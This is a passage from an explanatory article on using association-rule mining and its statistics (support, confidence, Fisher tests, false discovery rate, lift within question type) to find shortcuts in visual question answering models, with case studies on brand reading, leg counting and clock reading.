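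Liu and colleagues also treat rules as duplicates if their antecedents match the same cases, and keep only the rule with the longest antecedent. In the invented table, {what, grass}, {color, grass} and {what, color, grass} all match the same four cases, so this method would keep only {what, color, grass} as an antecedent for "green". The released code would drop that antecedent and keep the two shorter ones.

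The duplicates also affect how to read the finding that about 90% of the rules combine words and objects. Of the 24,157 antecedents in the example above, 162 contain only words, 6,195 only objects, and 17,800 both, so nearly three quarters of the candidates are mixed before anyone looks at the answers. Dancette and colleagues also report that the most confident rule matching an example is mixed 91.80% of the time. This figure has the same weakness, because a larger group of rules is more likely to contain the most confident one.

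### How little a rule may rest on

Manjunatha and colleagues report a rule that links the words "how", "many" and "burner", together with a visual word for a stove, to the answer "4". Its support is 3.73214 × 10⁻⁵ and its confidence is 0.38. Out of 214,354 questions, that support corresponds to 8. These 8 are 38% of the questions that meet the rule's conditions, so 21 questions meet them. The model answered "4" to 8 of these and something else to the other 13.

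This is a small sample for estimating how often the model gives the answer. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, runs from about 0.21 to 0.59, so the model might answer "4" to a fifth of such questions or to well over half. The papers don't report such intervals, and this one is calculated from their printed figures. It is probably too narrow, since it assumes 21 independent cases. Most questions in VQA v2 are paired with two similar images, so some of the 21 may be the same question asked twice.

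Other rules in the same tables are based on even less evidence. The support of a rule for the answer "texting" works out to 4 questions out of 10, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.69. The snow rule is unusually well supported by comparison, with more than 90 matches in each part of the dataset.

Stoves usually have four burners, which is an independent reason to believe the burner rule. Manjunatha and colleagues also found 33 questions in the validation set with the words "how", "many" and "burners", and the model's most common answer to them was "4". But most rules have no such background knowledge to support them, and the same counts would be much less convincing for a rule that linked, say, a frisbee to the answer "3".

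A researcher who can still run the model isn't limited to such small samples. The validation set contains only those 33 questions about burners, but anyone can photograph stoves and ask a current vision-language model the question 300 times. If the model answered "4" in 38% of those cases, the interval would narrow to about 0.33 to 0.44.

### Searching millions of candidates

The burner rule came from a search through a very large number of candidates, and such a search favours rules that happen to look strong in the data. The rule's interval does not account for this, because it is calculated as if the rule had been chosen in advance.

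Liu and colleagues explain the problem in terms of the p-value. For a rule, this is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the antecedent and the answer were independent. They calculate it with Fisher's exact test, which starts from the probability that exactly k of the n(X) matching cases have the answer:

P(k) = C(n(a), k) · C(n − n(a), n(X) − k) / C(n, n(X))

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of m. The p-value is the sum of P(k) over every k that is no more probable than the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. But if a program tests 1,000 meaningless rules at this level, about 50 will pass.

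A rule with few matches can't be very significant when its answer is common. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, half of 1,000 cases have a certain answer, and a rule matches five cases, all with that answer. The confidence is a perfect 1, but the p-value is 0.062. Rare answers are much less likely to fit a rule by accident, so in VQA the problem is worst for "yes" and "no". Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common among yes/no questions. If an irrelevant antecedent matches eight of these questions, the chance that all eight have the answer "yes" is about 1 in 256. Among 100,000 such antecedents, nearly 400 would produce a rule that predicts "yes" with perfect confidence.

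Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, found that standard methods discover many spurious patterns in random data. He also found that sound statistical tests rejected many of the patterns from real data.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 by the number of tests. For a million tests, a rule would need a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The burner rule would probably fail. Manjunatha and colleagues don't say what percentage of all "how many" questions the model answered with "4". If it was 10%, the chance of at least 8 such answers in 21 independent questions would be about 6 in 10,000. If it was 5%, the chance would be about 4 in a million. A million tests is also a low estimate, because Liu and colleagues count one test for every combination of a frequent antecedent and a possible answer, and a VQA model of this kind has 3,000 possible answers.

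The correction is so strict because it is designed to avoid even a single false rule. For exploratory work such as rule mining, Liu and colleagues prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rules among those accepted. The usual procedure sorts all N rules by p-value, finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 · i/N, and accepts every rule up to that point. About 5% of the accepted rules or fewer should be false. This seems to suit VQA better, since a researcher who wants candidates for further testing can tolerate some false ones.

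Neither VQA study reports p-values or corrects for the number of tests. Their thresholds don't reliably separate real rules from false ones, because the minimum support a rule needs depends on its confidence and on how common the answer is. Liu and colleagues note that low thresholds let false rules through and high ones discard real rules.

### Checking the rules on new data

Mining the rules on one part of the data and measuring them on another also helps to weed out patterns that arose by chance, since these are unlikely to recur. Dancette and colleagues applied the rules they had mined from the training set to the validation set. Confidences were slightly lower overall, but many rules remained above 0.3, and more rules had a confidence between 0.9 and 1 than in the training set.

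This is good evidence that the collection as a whole captures real regularities in VQA v2. It is weaker evidence for individual rules, because many of them match very few validation questions. One rule for the answer "tennis racket" has a confidence of 75% on 26 training examples, but matches only three validation questions and is right about one of them. Having few matches can also push a rule's confidence up. A rule that is right 60% of the time has a more than 20% chance of being right about all three of its matches, which would give it a confidence of 100%. This may partly explain the larger number of rules near 100% on the validation set.

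Manjunatha and colleagues mined and reported their rules on the same validation questions, so their tables include no such check. They could have mined rules from half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Both images for a question, and all other questions about those images, would have to go into the same half, or the second half would partly repeat the first. Halving the data would also have left the burner rule with about four supporting questions in each half.

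### Comparing a rule with its question type

A rule can predict well on new data even if its antecedent contains an irrelevant condition. If most questions starting with "Is there" have the answer "yes", then a rule that requires the words "is" and "there" and a tree in the image will predict "yes" successfully in any sample, even if the tree is irrelevant.

Hämäläinen and Webb give an extreme example of a search that relies on support and confidence alone. In Covtype, a well-known benchmark dataset, the top 197,183,686 rules found this way all have a lift below 1. Their consequents are so common that the rules reach high confidence even though the antecedents make the consequents less likely.

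Ordinary lift isn't strict enough for VQA, because an answer's overall frequency depends mostly on which questions people asked. Almost any rule about a colour has a high lift, simply because nobody answers "green" to "How many dogs are there?". A better comparison is with the same type of question:

lift within type = confidence / share of the answer among questions of that type

In the invented table, the rule {color, grass} → green has a lift of 1.88 over all ten cases. But the model answered "green" to four of the six "what color" questions, or 67%. The rule's confidence is 0.75, so its lift within that question type is only 0.75/0.67, or about 1.1. Once a question is known to ask "what color", the word "grass" adds little to the prediction.

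The difference can be just as large in real data. In VQA v1, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the "What sport is" questions. A rule that predicted "tennis" for these questions with a confidence of 0.45 would pass the thresholds in both studies, even though its items other than the question words would contribute almost nothing. Dancette and colleagues' filter for longer rules partly addresses this problem, since {is, there, tree in the image} → yes must have a higher confidence than {is, there} → yes. Manjunatha and colleagues have no equivalent filter, and their tables don't show how often the model gave each answer to questions of the same type.

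Liu and colleagues describe a test that can combine this comparison with a correction for the size of the search. The program shuffles the answers at random among the cases, which breaks any link between antecedents and answers, and recalculates every rule's p-value. It doesn't have to search for the rules again, because the antecedents still match the same cases. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how strong the best accidental rules tend to be, and a real rule has to be stronger. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, shuffling detected real rules more often than the other corrections did, but took much more computing. For VQA, a researcher could shuffle the answers only within each question type. The "what color" questions would then still have colours as answers, the "how many" questions would still have numbers, and a rule would pass the test only if its remaining words or objects helped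 predict the answer.

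## Rules that replace reading, counting and giving reasons

A list of rules can help identify skills that a model lacks. If a model can read brand names, its answer to "What brand is the laptop?" should depend on the logo in each photograph, so one brand should dominate the answers only if most of the laptops are of that brand. If the model keeps giving the same answer for different images, it may be relying on a shortcut.

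A dominant answer doesn't prove that the skill is missing, since the answer may be correct, as "four" is for the number of legs on almost every giraffe. The absence of a rule doesn't prove that the skill works, either. The Kazemi and Elqursh model can't return most book titles, but if its wrong answers differ from book to book, none will be frequent enough to form a rule. A rule may also be missing because the dataset has too few questions of the right kind.

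The annotators' answers to the same questions make a rule easier to interpret. Suppose a model answers "Wilson" for 12 of 21 tennis rackets. If Wilson made only 5 of them, the model overuses the name. If Wilson made 12, the totals agree, but the model may still be giving the name to the wrong rackets, since about 7 of any 12 picked at random would be Wilsons. Manjunatha and colleagues don't include this comparison with their rules, and remark only that the model's answers about stove burners resembled the annotators'.

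### Brand names and letters

The table shows some of the rules that Manjunatha and colleagues found for questions that seem to require reading. The counts are calculated from the published support and confidence, which both refer to the model's answers.

| Question words | Visual word | Answer | Questions with this answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what, brand | tennis | Wilson | 12 of 21 | 0.57 |
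| what, brand | laptop | Dell | 20 of 49 | 0.41 |
| what, brand, computer | laptop | Apple | 10 of 22 | 0.45 |
| what, brand | toothbrush | Colgate | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |
| what, brand | aircraft | JetBlue | 5 of 13 | 0.38 |
| how, many, letter | stop sign | 4 | 5 of 7 | 0.71 |

The brand rules look like guesses from the type of object. A toothbrush suggests Colgate even if no name is visible, and a tennis scene suggests Wilson. But the model didn't give the rule's answer to 29 of the 49 laptop questions, so something else in the question or image, possibly the logo, must also have affected its answers. Apple's logo is a picture, so a model could identify it without being able to read.

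The stop sign rule is correct for every sign that says "STOP", and for the "ALTO" and "PARE" signs of Spanish-speaking countries. It fails in Quebec, where many signs say "ARRÊT". If a dataset has few photographs from Quebec, a model can do well on it without counting the letters, and a researcher has little chance of finding out whether the model counts them.

In the same year, Singh and colleagues released TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs. Reading such text has since become a standard ability of vision-language models. High accuracy on ordinary photographs still leaves some doubt about how the models read it, because the word on a sign is usually the one its surroundings suggest. A model could recognise a few letters and guess the word from the scene.

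*When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models read a word or guess it from the scene. It uses 781 generated pictures, each containing a misspelt word in a scene that matches the correct spelling, such as a sign that says "dolphiin" next to a dolphin. A red box marks the word, and the prompt asks the model to return only the text inside it. The correct spelling appears nowhere else in the picture, and the researchers kept a picture only if the misspelling was legible when cropped out of its scene. A model that returns "dolphin" has therefore given the expected word instead of reading the sign.

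The 15 models gave the expected word 26% of the time on average, ranging from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash to 59% for InternVL3-38B, an open-weight model. The rate was 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19% for GPT-5.5. The best models copied the misspelling correctly in about 90% of the pictures, so they can clearly read the text but don't always rely on it.

Cheng and colleagues greyed out everything outside the red box to find out how much the scene contributed. In another test, they cropped the picture to the word and a small margin, and enlarged it where necessary. The table shows how often four models gave the expected word in each case, in per cent.

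| Model | Whole picture | Scene greyed out | Cropped to the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4 | 24.3 | 7.6 |

The word looked the same in the first two columns, so the scene must have caused the difference. This resembles the rule for Wilson, where a tennis scene goes with a brand name. But greying out the scene also removes clutter, which might make any word easier to read. So the researchers pasted identical patches of text into two kinds of scene, one that suggested the correct spelling and one where it was natural to copy the text exactly, such as a setting for identification codes. Across 11 models, the expected word appeared in 11.2% of answers when the scene suggested the correct spelling and 6.9% when it suggested exact copying. The meaning of the scene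 seems to matter, though less than the grey mask alone would suggest.

Models still made some of the errors when there was no scene. Training on a lot of text could lead a model to prefer "leopard" to "ieopard" wherever the word appears. In rule-mining terms, the word itself is the only visual item in this rule. The model may also simply misread the word, since a lower-case "l" and "i" look alike. Models gave the expected word for 60% of the misspellings that swapped these two letters, compared with 37% for other swaps of similar-looking characters. They also corrected 45% of words with at least ten letters, but only 14% of those with four or five.

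More reasoning didn't reliably help. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, gave the expected word instead of the one shown 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the ordinary version. When shown the word "uher", the thinking version first repeated it correctly, then expressed doubt about it and answered "usher". The 32-billion-parameter versions differed by a similar amount, but the largest pair showed no difference. All these rates come from pictures designed to mislead, so they don't show how often the models misread ordinary signs.

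*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) describes a rarer error that is closer to a fixed answer. The experiment used documents in which one highlighted word had altered characters. In an audiobook listing about the keto diet, the altered word was "health", and the model returned "keto" for all three kinds of alteration, although they produced different strings. A model deciphering the characters would probably have made different mistakes for different strings. Answers that matched neither the altered word nor the original made up about 4% of the total, and most of them were prominent words from elsewhere in the document.

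### Legs, stripes and logos

Manjunatha and colleagues report that, among questions containing "how" and "many", the model answered "100" to 26 of 34 about a zebra's stripes and 21 of 23 about a giraffe's spots. The giraffe rule has a confidence of 0.91, the highest in their tables. The model almost certainly didn't count the spots, but a person probably wouldn't either. If several annotators also wrote "100" to mean "a lot", the model could get full credit by learning that convention.

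The rule that giraffes have four legs is much weaker. The model answered "4" to only 5 of the 15 matching questions. Some of the other questions may have been about several giraffes or about legs hidden behind a fence, so a different answer could be right. Even if the model had answered "4" every time, showing whether it had counted would take a picture of a giraffe with more or fewer than four legs.

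Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals, and discarded any picture in which the three or five legs weren't clearly visible. They also altered the logos on cars and shoes, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. The prompts were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?". Five models first answered every question correctly on a set of unaltered images. On the altered animals, they gave the right number of legs only 2% of the time on average, and 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number. People who looked at a picture for two seconds counted the legs almost perfectly.

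The table shows accuracy in per cent on the altered images. The first five models are from the main experiment, and the researchers tested the other three separately.

| Model | Animal legs | Logos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| o4-mini | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| Grok-4 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| Moondream-2B | 74.4 | 16.9 |

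Moondream-2B, a small model trained specifically to count, scored 74% on the animals. This shows that the extra legs were visible enough for a model to find, and that the larger models' failure has little to do with their size. The logo scores are harder to interpret. The five main models averaged 18% on shoes but less than 1% on cars, where the emblem takes up a small part of the picture. A model might answer with the usual number of rings because it knows the brand, or because it can't make out the emblem and guesses.

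The paper's headline figure is an average accuracy of 17% over seven tasks. One of these tasks consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which random guessing would score 50%. The average for the other six is about 11%.

Vo and colleagues also tested whether different prompts could stop the models from giving the usual answer. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised average accuracy by about two points. For the animal pictures, the researchers also tried a stronger prompt. They included one normal and one five-legged animal as examples, described the labels as verified, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. With this prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. Some of this gain may come from guessing, because most of the test animals had five legs, like the unusual example in the prompt.

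With the hint, the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only to 8%. The model had largely stopped following the rule and still couldn't count the legs. So a strong rule can hide the fact that a model lacks the skill the rule replaced.

In another experiment, researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open-weight model, to distinguish animals with four legs from animals with five. The classifier was right 95% of the time, while the complete model scored 50%, no better than chance, and answered "4" for over 99% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89%, so most of the information about leg count was still present just before the model answered.

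Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the vision encoder detects. The experiment supports this only in part. The classifier had thousands of training examples for this one distinction, and might have picked up traces that the image generator left when it drew the extra leg. The complete model also scored only 66% when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, although no prior knowledge favours either number. It seems to have been poor at counting in general, and worse with familiar animals.

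*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including some from 2026, with four-option multiple-choice questions about 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has a normal subject and a copy with a different number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models chose the usual number for 39% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11%. If poor counting alone had caused the errors, they should have been spread more evenly over the wrong options.

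Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the edited ones. The open-weight Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B did better on the edited pictures, with 65% and 62%, and GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open-weight models. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning for this comparison. In a separate test with four open-weight models, switching reasoning on raised accuracy on the edited pictures by an average of four points.

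The rise from 2% on animal legs in the earlier study to 49.5% here doesn't measure progress, because the tests differ. The later one offers four options, so guessing alone yields about 25%, and many of its edits are easier to notice than one extra leg. Models gave the usual number about two thirds of the time when the edit removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, but only 22–36% of the time when it added something, depending on how much it added. A test that only adds parts would therefore underestimate how often models rely on the usual number.

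Alzahrani and colleagues also checked whether the animal's name in the question triggers the usual answer. Replacing words like "parrot" with "animal" changed almost nothing. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the edited pictures by about four points. Both results suggest the models recognise the animal in the picture and then recall its number of legs. If so, the giraffe rule from 2019 has the right form, because it combines question words about counting legs with a visual item for the animal.

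Developers now report results on the altered animals and logos when they release a model. In *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, ByteDance Seed claims industry-leading scores on VLMsAreBiased, the test by Vo, Dang and colleagues. A leading score may still be low, since GPT-5 averaged only 31% over the seven tasks. Once a test is widely known, a good score may also come from training on similar pictures.

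*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Before the training, both models scored close to 100% on normal animals and 0% on those with an extra leg. Afterwards, they scored between 22% and 35% on the altered animals, depending on the model and the training method. They improved less, and less consistently, on other kinds of altered objects. The training had weakened the rule about legs without teaching the models to count whatever is in the picture. Training could therefore raise the score on the leg test while leaving the rules for stripes and logos almost unchanged.

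### Reasons and places

Six of the eight rules that Manjunatha and colleagues print for "why" questions contain no visual word, even though such questions seem to require reasoning. Questions with "why" and "helmet" received the answer "safety" 10 times out of 13, and those with "why" and "blurry" received "movement" 13 times out of 28. In the other four, "fence" and "orange" each lead to "safety", "arm" leads to "balance" and "wet" leads to "surfing". The two remaining rules combine "why" with a visual word for an umbrella and lead to "raining" and "shade".

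Manjunatha and colleagues take the missing visual words as strong evidence that the model memorised the answers and did no reasoning. They add that one could show the model an unrelated image, ask why the photograph is blurry, and still get "movement", but they don't report trying it.

The format of the table is another possible explanation. People wear helmets on bicycles, on skateboards and on baseball fields, and these scenes belong to different visual words. If the 10 answers of "safety" are spread over four or five visual words, each combination occurs only two or three times. The smallest count behind any rule in the paper is four, so all of these combinations could have been too rare to become rules, even if the model had used the image every time.

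The low confidence of some rules is also evidence against pure memorisation. The model gave an answer other than "movement" to 15 of the 28 questions with "why" and "blurry", and it answered "surfing" to only a third of the questions with "why" and "wet". Either the other words in the question or the image must have changed the answer. The helmet rule is stronger, but it reveals little about the model, because the question tests common knowledge and a person could also answer "safety" without seeing the photograph.

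Replacing the picture with a blank image is a simple way to check whether a model can answer from the question alone. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) did this before studying why models fail on factual questions about pictures. They swapped each picture for a white canvas and discarded the question if any of their four models still answered it correctly. Together with a filter that removed yes/no and either-or questions, this reduced one dataset from 6,300 questions to 4,863, and another, about plants and animals, from 4,400 to 2,116. Applied to the "why" rules, the check would show whether the words alone are enough to produce "safety" or "movement", but it wouldn't prove that the model ignores a real photograph when it has one.

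In the same study, the 2019 model answered "airport" to 47 of 77 "where" questions when its attention was on an aircraft, and "zoo" to 29 of 54 when it was on a giraffe. For elephants, it answered "Africa" with a confidence of 0.38. That answer is wrong for an Asian elephant, but the rule linking elephants to "Africa" doesn't show why the model makes the mistake. The model may be unable to tell Asian elephants from African ones, or it may tell them apart and still give the more common answer.

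To separate these cases, the researchers ask the model whether the picture shows the correct species and whether it shows each of three others. The model passes if it says "yes" to the correct name and "no" to the rest. If it passes but answers the original question wrongly, they ask again with the name included, for example "Where do Asian elephants live?" A model that now answers correctly knows the fact and can recognise the animal, but didn't connect the two when it had only the picture. A rule such as "elephant, therefore Africa" could plausibly explain that failure. If the model fails the recognition test, its vision must improve before anyone can attribute its wrong answer to such a rule.

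### Men, women and "texting"

Manjunatha and colleagues noticed a difference between questions about men and women. When the question contained "what", "doing" and "man", rules with different visual words led to surfing (38 of 59 questions), skateboarding (29 of 36), snowboarding (14 of 28) and playing Wii (6 of 13). The only rule they print for "woman" leads to "texting". They write that searches for "she", "woman", "girl" and "lady" turned up only stereotypical answers like this one, even at very low support, and they suspect that the COCO photographs are the cause.

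The rule for "texting" is based on 4 questions out of 10. In those four, the model was asked what a woman was doing, attended to one particular kind of image patch, and answered "texting". The answers may have been right, since the women may have been holding phones. The rule can't show that the model treats women differently from men, because the paper doesn't report how often the model answered "texting" for men with the same kind of patch.

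The absence of sports from the rules for women is more interesting, but it could come from an imbalance in the photographs. Suppose they show ten surfing men for every surfing woman. The 38 answers of "surfing" for men would then correspond to about four for women, even if the model recognised surfers of both sexes equally well. Those four could easily be spread over several visual words and never form a rule. The imbalance would be worth knowing about, but the absence of a rule wouldn't show that the model had learned a stereotype.

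To test the model itself, a researcher would need equal numbers of photographs of men and women doing the same things. If the model answered "surfing" for 90% of the surfing men and 60% of the surfing women, and "texting" for some of the others, it would have a problem that an imbalance in the test photographs couldn't explain. The comparison should also include men and women holding a phone without using it, since a stereotype is most likely to affect the answer when the picture is ambiguous.

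## Rules that replace telling the time

Questions about time share a few words but require different skills. A person can often answer "What time of day is it?" from the light in a photograph, but to answer "What time does the clock show?" they have to read the hands. Manjunatha and colleagues open their paper with four rules for such questions, which they mined from the model's answers.

| Question words | Visual word | Answer |
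|---|---|---|
| what, time, day | bright sky | afternoon |
| what, time, day | night sky | night |
| what, time, year | leafless trees | fall |
| what, time, clock, show | clock face | 11:30 |

The first three rules are reasonable guesses. A bright sky doesn't distinguish morning from afternoon, and trees are leafless in winter as well as autumn, but the photograph often contains no better evidence. The two rules for "day" also suggest that the model used the image, because the question words are the same but the answer changes with the sky.

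The clock rule is different because a clock face shows one exact time. Manjunatha and colleagues report that the model tends to answer in the format "HH:MM" when the image contains a clock face, so it had learnt what form a correct answer takes. But 11:30 is only one of the 720 times a twelve-hour clock can show to the minute. Unless many of the clocks stood at 11:30, the model was giving a fixed answer instead of reading the clock.

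The rule may describe only a minority of the model's answers about clocks. The figure that lists it gives no support or confidence, and the minimum confidence in the study was 0.2, so the model may have answered "11:30" to as few as a fifth of the matching questions. The model may answer in the right format much more often, but no single rule can express this because the table has a separate item for each time of day. A researcher would have to add a single item covering every answer in the form of a time.

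The model's design made real clock reading difficult. Its fixed list of answers probably lacks many of the 720 times a clock can show, and a clock that takes up a tenth of the picture's width covers only one or two cells of the model's image grid in each direction. The scoring also gave no credit for close answers. If all the annotators wrote "11:30", an answer of "11:29" earned nothing, so a model that located the hands only roughly would score little better than one that always gave the most common time.

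### From 11:30 to 10:10

Vision-language models can answer a clock question with any time, but many give one time especially often. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu et al., 2025) introduced MeasureBench, a set of 2,442 questions about reading instruments such as clocks, rulers, pressure gauges and water meters. About half of the images are real and the rest are synthetic. The researchers counted how often each model's answers about clocks contained "10:10". The corresponding rule is {clock face} → 10:10, and the table gives its confidence for several models as a percentage of their answers.

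| Model | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.9 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29.7 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.7 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0 | 1.9 |

The percentages are consistent with totals of 118 real and 270 synthetic clocks, so Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 86 of the real clocks and 137 of the synthetic ones.

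The frequent answer "10:10" was rarely correct, because Lin and colleagues deliberately avoided real images that showed 10:10 and sampled the times of the synthetic clocks evenly. Among 270 evenly sampled clocks, one would expect fewer than one to show exactly 10:10 and about four to be within five minutes of it. The figures for real images are slightly less certain, because some of those clocks may have shown 10:08 or 10:09, which would make "10:10" a near miss.

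Most of the models gave this answer more often for real images than for synthetic ones. Real images may look more like advertisements, in which case the rule's antecedent should include the style of the picture as well as the clock. They may also be harder to read, so the models default to this answer more often. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Lin and colleagues think the habit comes from the training data, because advertisements and product listings usually show clocks at 10:10. Outsiders can seldom examine this data directly, but image generators offer indirect evidence because they also learn from large collections of photographs and reproduce what is typical in them. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 generators for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10. When the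 prompt asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 most current generators still drew a quarter of the clocks at 10:10.

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, found the same bias towards 10:10. They asked for a range of times, and 10:10 was the most common result for four generators, accounting for 26% to 48% of the readable clocks. Systems that draw clocks and systems that read them therefore both favour 10:10, and photographs are a plausible common source. Neither study traces the bias to particular training images, and Cazzaniga notes that his experiment can't identify its origin.

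### Removing the habit

Lin and colleagues tested their explanation by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,900 synthetic images of instruments, in which the clocks showed evenly spread times. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several answers to each question and received a reward mainly for correct readings. After training, the model answered "10:10" for 4 clocks in real images (3.39%), down from 28 (23.73%).

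Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the habit came from unbalanced training data. But the reward would discourage any frequent wrong answer, whatever its origin, so the experiment is better evidence that training can remove the habit than that advertisements caused it.

The model still read instruments poorly after it lost the habit, and its accuracy on real images of all types rose only from 14.6% to 19.7%. Even if it had correctly read all 24 clocks that accounted for the drop in "10:10" answers, they would explain less than 2 of those 5 percentage points. The largest gains were mostly on simpler instruments, such as digital displays and dials with a single needle. Many of the former "10:10" answers therefore probably became other wrong times.

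Llama 4 Scout never answered "10:10" for a real clock, but it read only 8.2% of the real dials (clocks and gauges) correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had by far the strongest habit of answering "10:10", read 12.2% correctly. A researcher who looked only for the 10:10 rule would have judged Llama 4 Scout the better clock reader.

The remaining errors come mainly from misjudging where a pointer is. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original comparison, gave the right unit for 96.2% of the real images but the right value for only 30.7%. Like the 2019 model with its "HH:MM" answers, it usually gave the right kind of answer. Detailed instructions on how to read each type of instrument raised Gemini's overall score by 1.6 percentage points and GPT-5's by 0.1, so a lack of knowledge about the procedure doesn't seem to be the problem.

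Lin and colleagues also found a weaker tendency with other instruments. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered with multiples of ten, such as 10 and 20, much more often than those were the correct readings. The corresponding rule is "if the image shows a gauge, answer with a round number". People also round their readings, but the true values in the benchmark did not peak at multiples of ten, and the peaks in the model's answers shrank after the reinforcement learning.

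Another training method shows how easily new regularities can replace old ones. When the researchers trained the same model to reproduce the correct answers directly, its accuracy rose from 10.9% to 29.7% on synthetic images but fell from 14.6% to 12.5% on real ones. The model had apparently learnt features of the synthetic images that did not help it read real instruments.

### Which hand is the hour hand?

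A model can give a different time for every clock and still rely on a shortcut. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, tested GPT-4.1 on three sets of synthetic clocks: one with ordinary round dials, one with dials distorted like those in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and one with thin, arrow-tipped hands. They measured the average error over 150 random times for each set, trained the model on 300 further examples of each kind, and measured the error again.

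| Clock | Error before training | Error after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 232 seconds | 34 seconds | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 1,381 seconds | 784 seconds | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 3,727 seconds | 2,894 seconds | 22% |

Before training, the average error was about 4 minutes on normal clocks, 23 minutes on distorted ones and 62 minutes on those with thin hands. The thin hands caused far larger errors than the distorted dials, although the dials look much stranger to a person. Training also reduced the errors on clocks with thin hands by the smallest proportion.

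Fu and colleagues could classify 144 of the model's answers for clocks with thin hands. In 45 of them, the model had confused the hour and minute hands. At three o'clock, for example, swapping the hands gives "12:15", which is wrong by 2 hours and 45 minutes. The average error was about 2 hours and 48 minutes in the 45 confused cases, compared with 15 minutes in the other 99. The confused cases contributed more than four fifths of the total error across these 144 answers.

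The thin hands might also have been harder to see. To check this, Fu and colleagues drew clocks with only an hour hand and asked the model which of the 60 marks on the dial it pointed to. The average error was 6.5 degrees for normal hands and 8.1 degrees for thin ones with arrowheads. This difference is too small to explain errors of several hours, so the main difficulty seems to have been telling the hands apart.

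Fu and colleagues suggest that the model relies too much on the thickness of the hands. The candidate rule is that the thicker hand is the hour hand. This works on many real clocks, but not when the hands are equally thin. A person can still compare their lengths in that case.

The evidence for this rule is incomplete. The altered hands were thinner and a different shape, so the arrowheads may have contributed to the confusion. Thickness also can't have been the model's only cue. If the model had guessed between the two main hands whenever thickness didn't help, it should have confused them in about 72 of the 144 cases, not 45. It probably also used their length or position, at least some of the time. A clock with a short, thin hour hand and a long, thick minute hand would be a better test, because a model that followed the rule would swap the hands almost every time.

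Neither of the tables used for rule mining could contain this rule, because they have one item for a clock, whatever its hands look like, and no item for a comparison between two parts of the same object. The rule also determines how the model interprets the hands, not which answer it gives, since the answer depends on where they point. A model that followed the rule perfectly could give all 720 times, none of them often enough to stand out.

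A researcher could reveal this habit by recording the kind of mistake in each wrong answer. Cazzaniga similarly sorts drawn clocks into categories such as correct, 10:10 and "hands swapped". If a table of a model's answers included "hands swapped" as an item, along with items for the hands' thickness and shape, mining could find that thin hands lead to swapped readings. But the researcher would have to suspect that the hands mattered before adding those items.

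Larger visual vocabularies are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. *State Beyond Appearance* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the image features of Qwen3-VL-4B using pictures that showed each dial reading from different angles and in different light. For 77% of the pictures, the one with the most similar features showed the same reading, so the features contained considerable information about the reading. But the readings hardly formed separate groups. Their silhouette score, which is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07. Clustering such features into visual words would therefore tend to group clocks by appearance rather than by the time they show.

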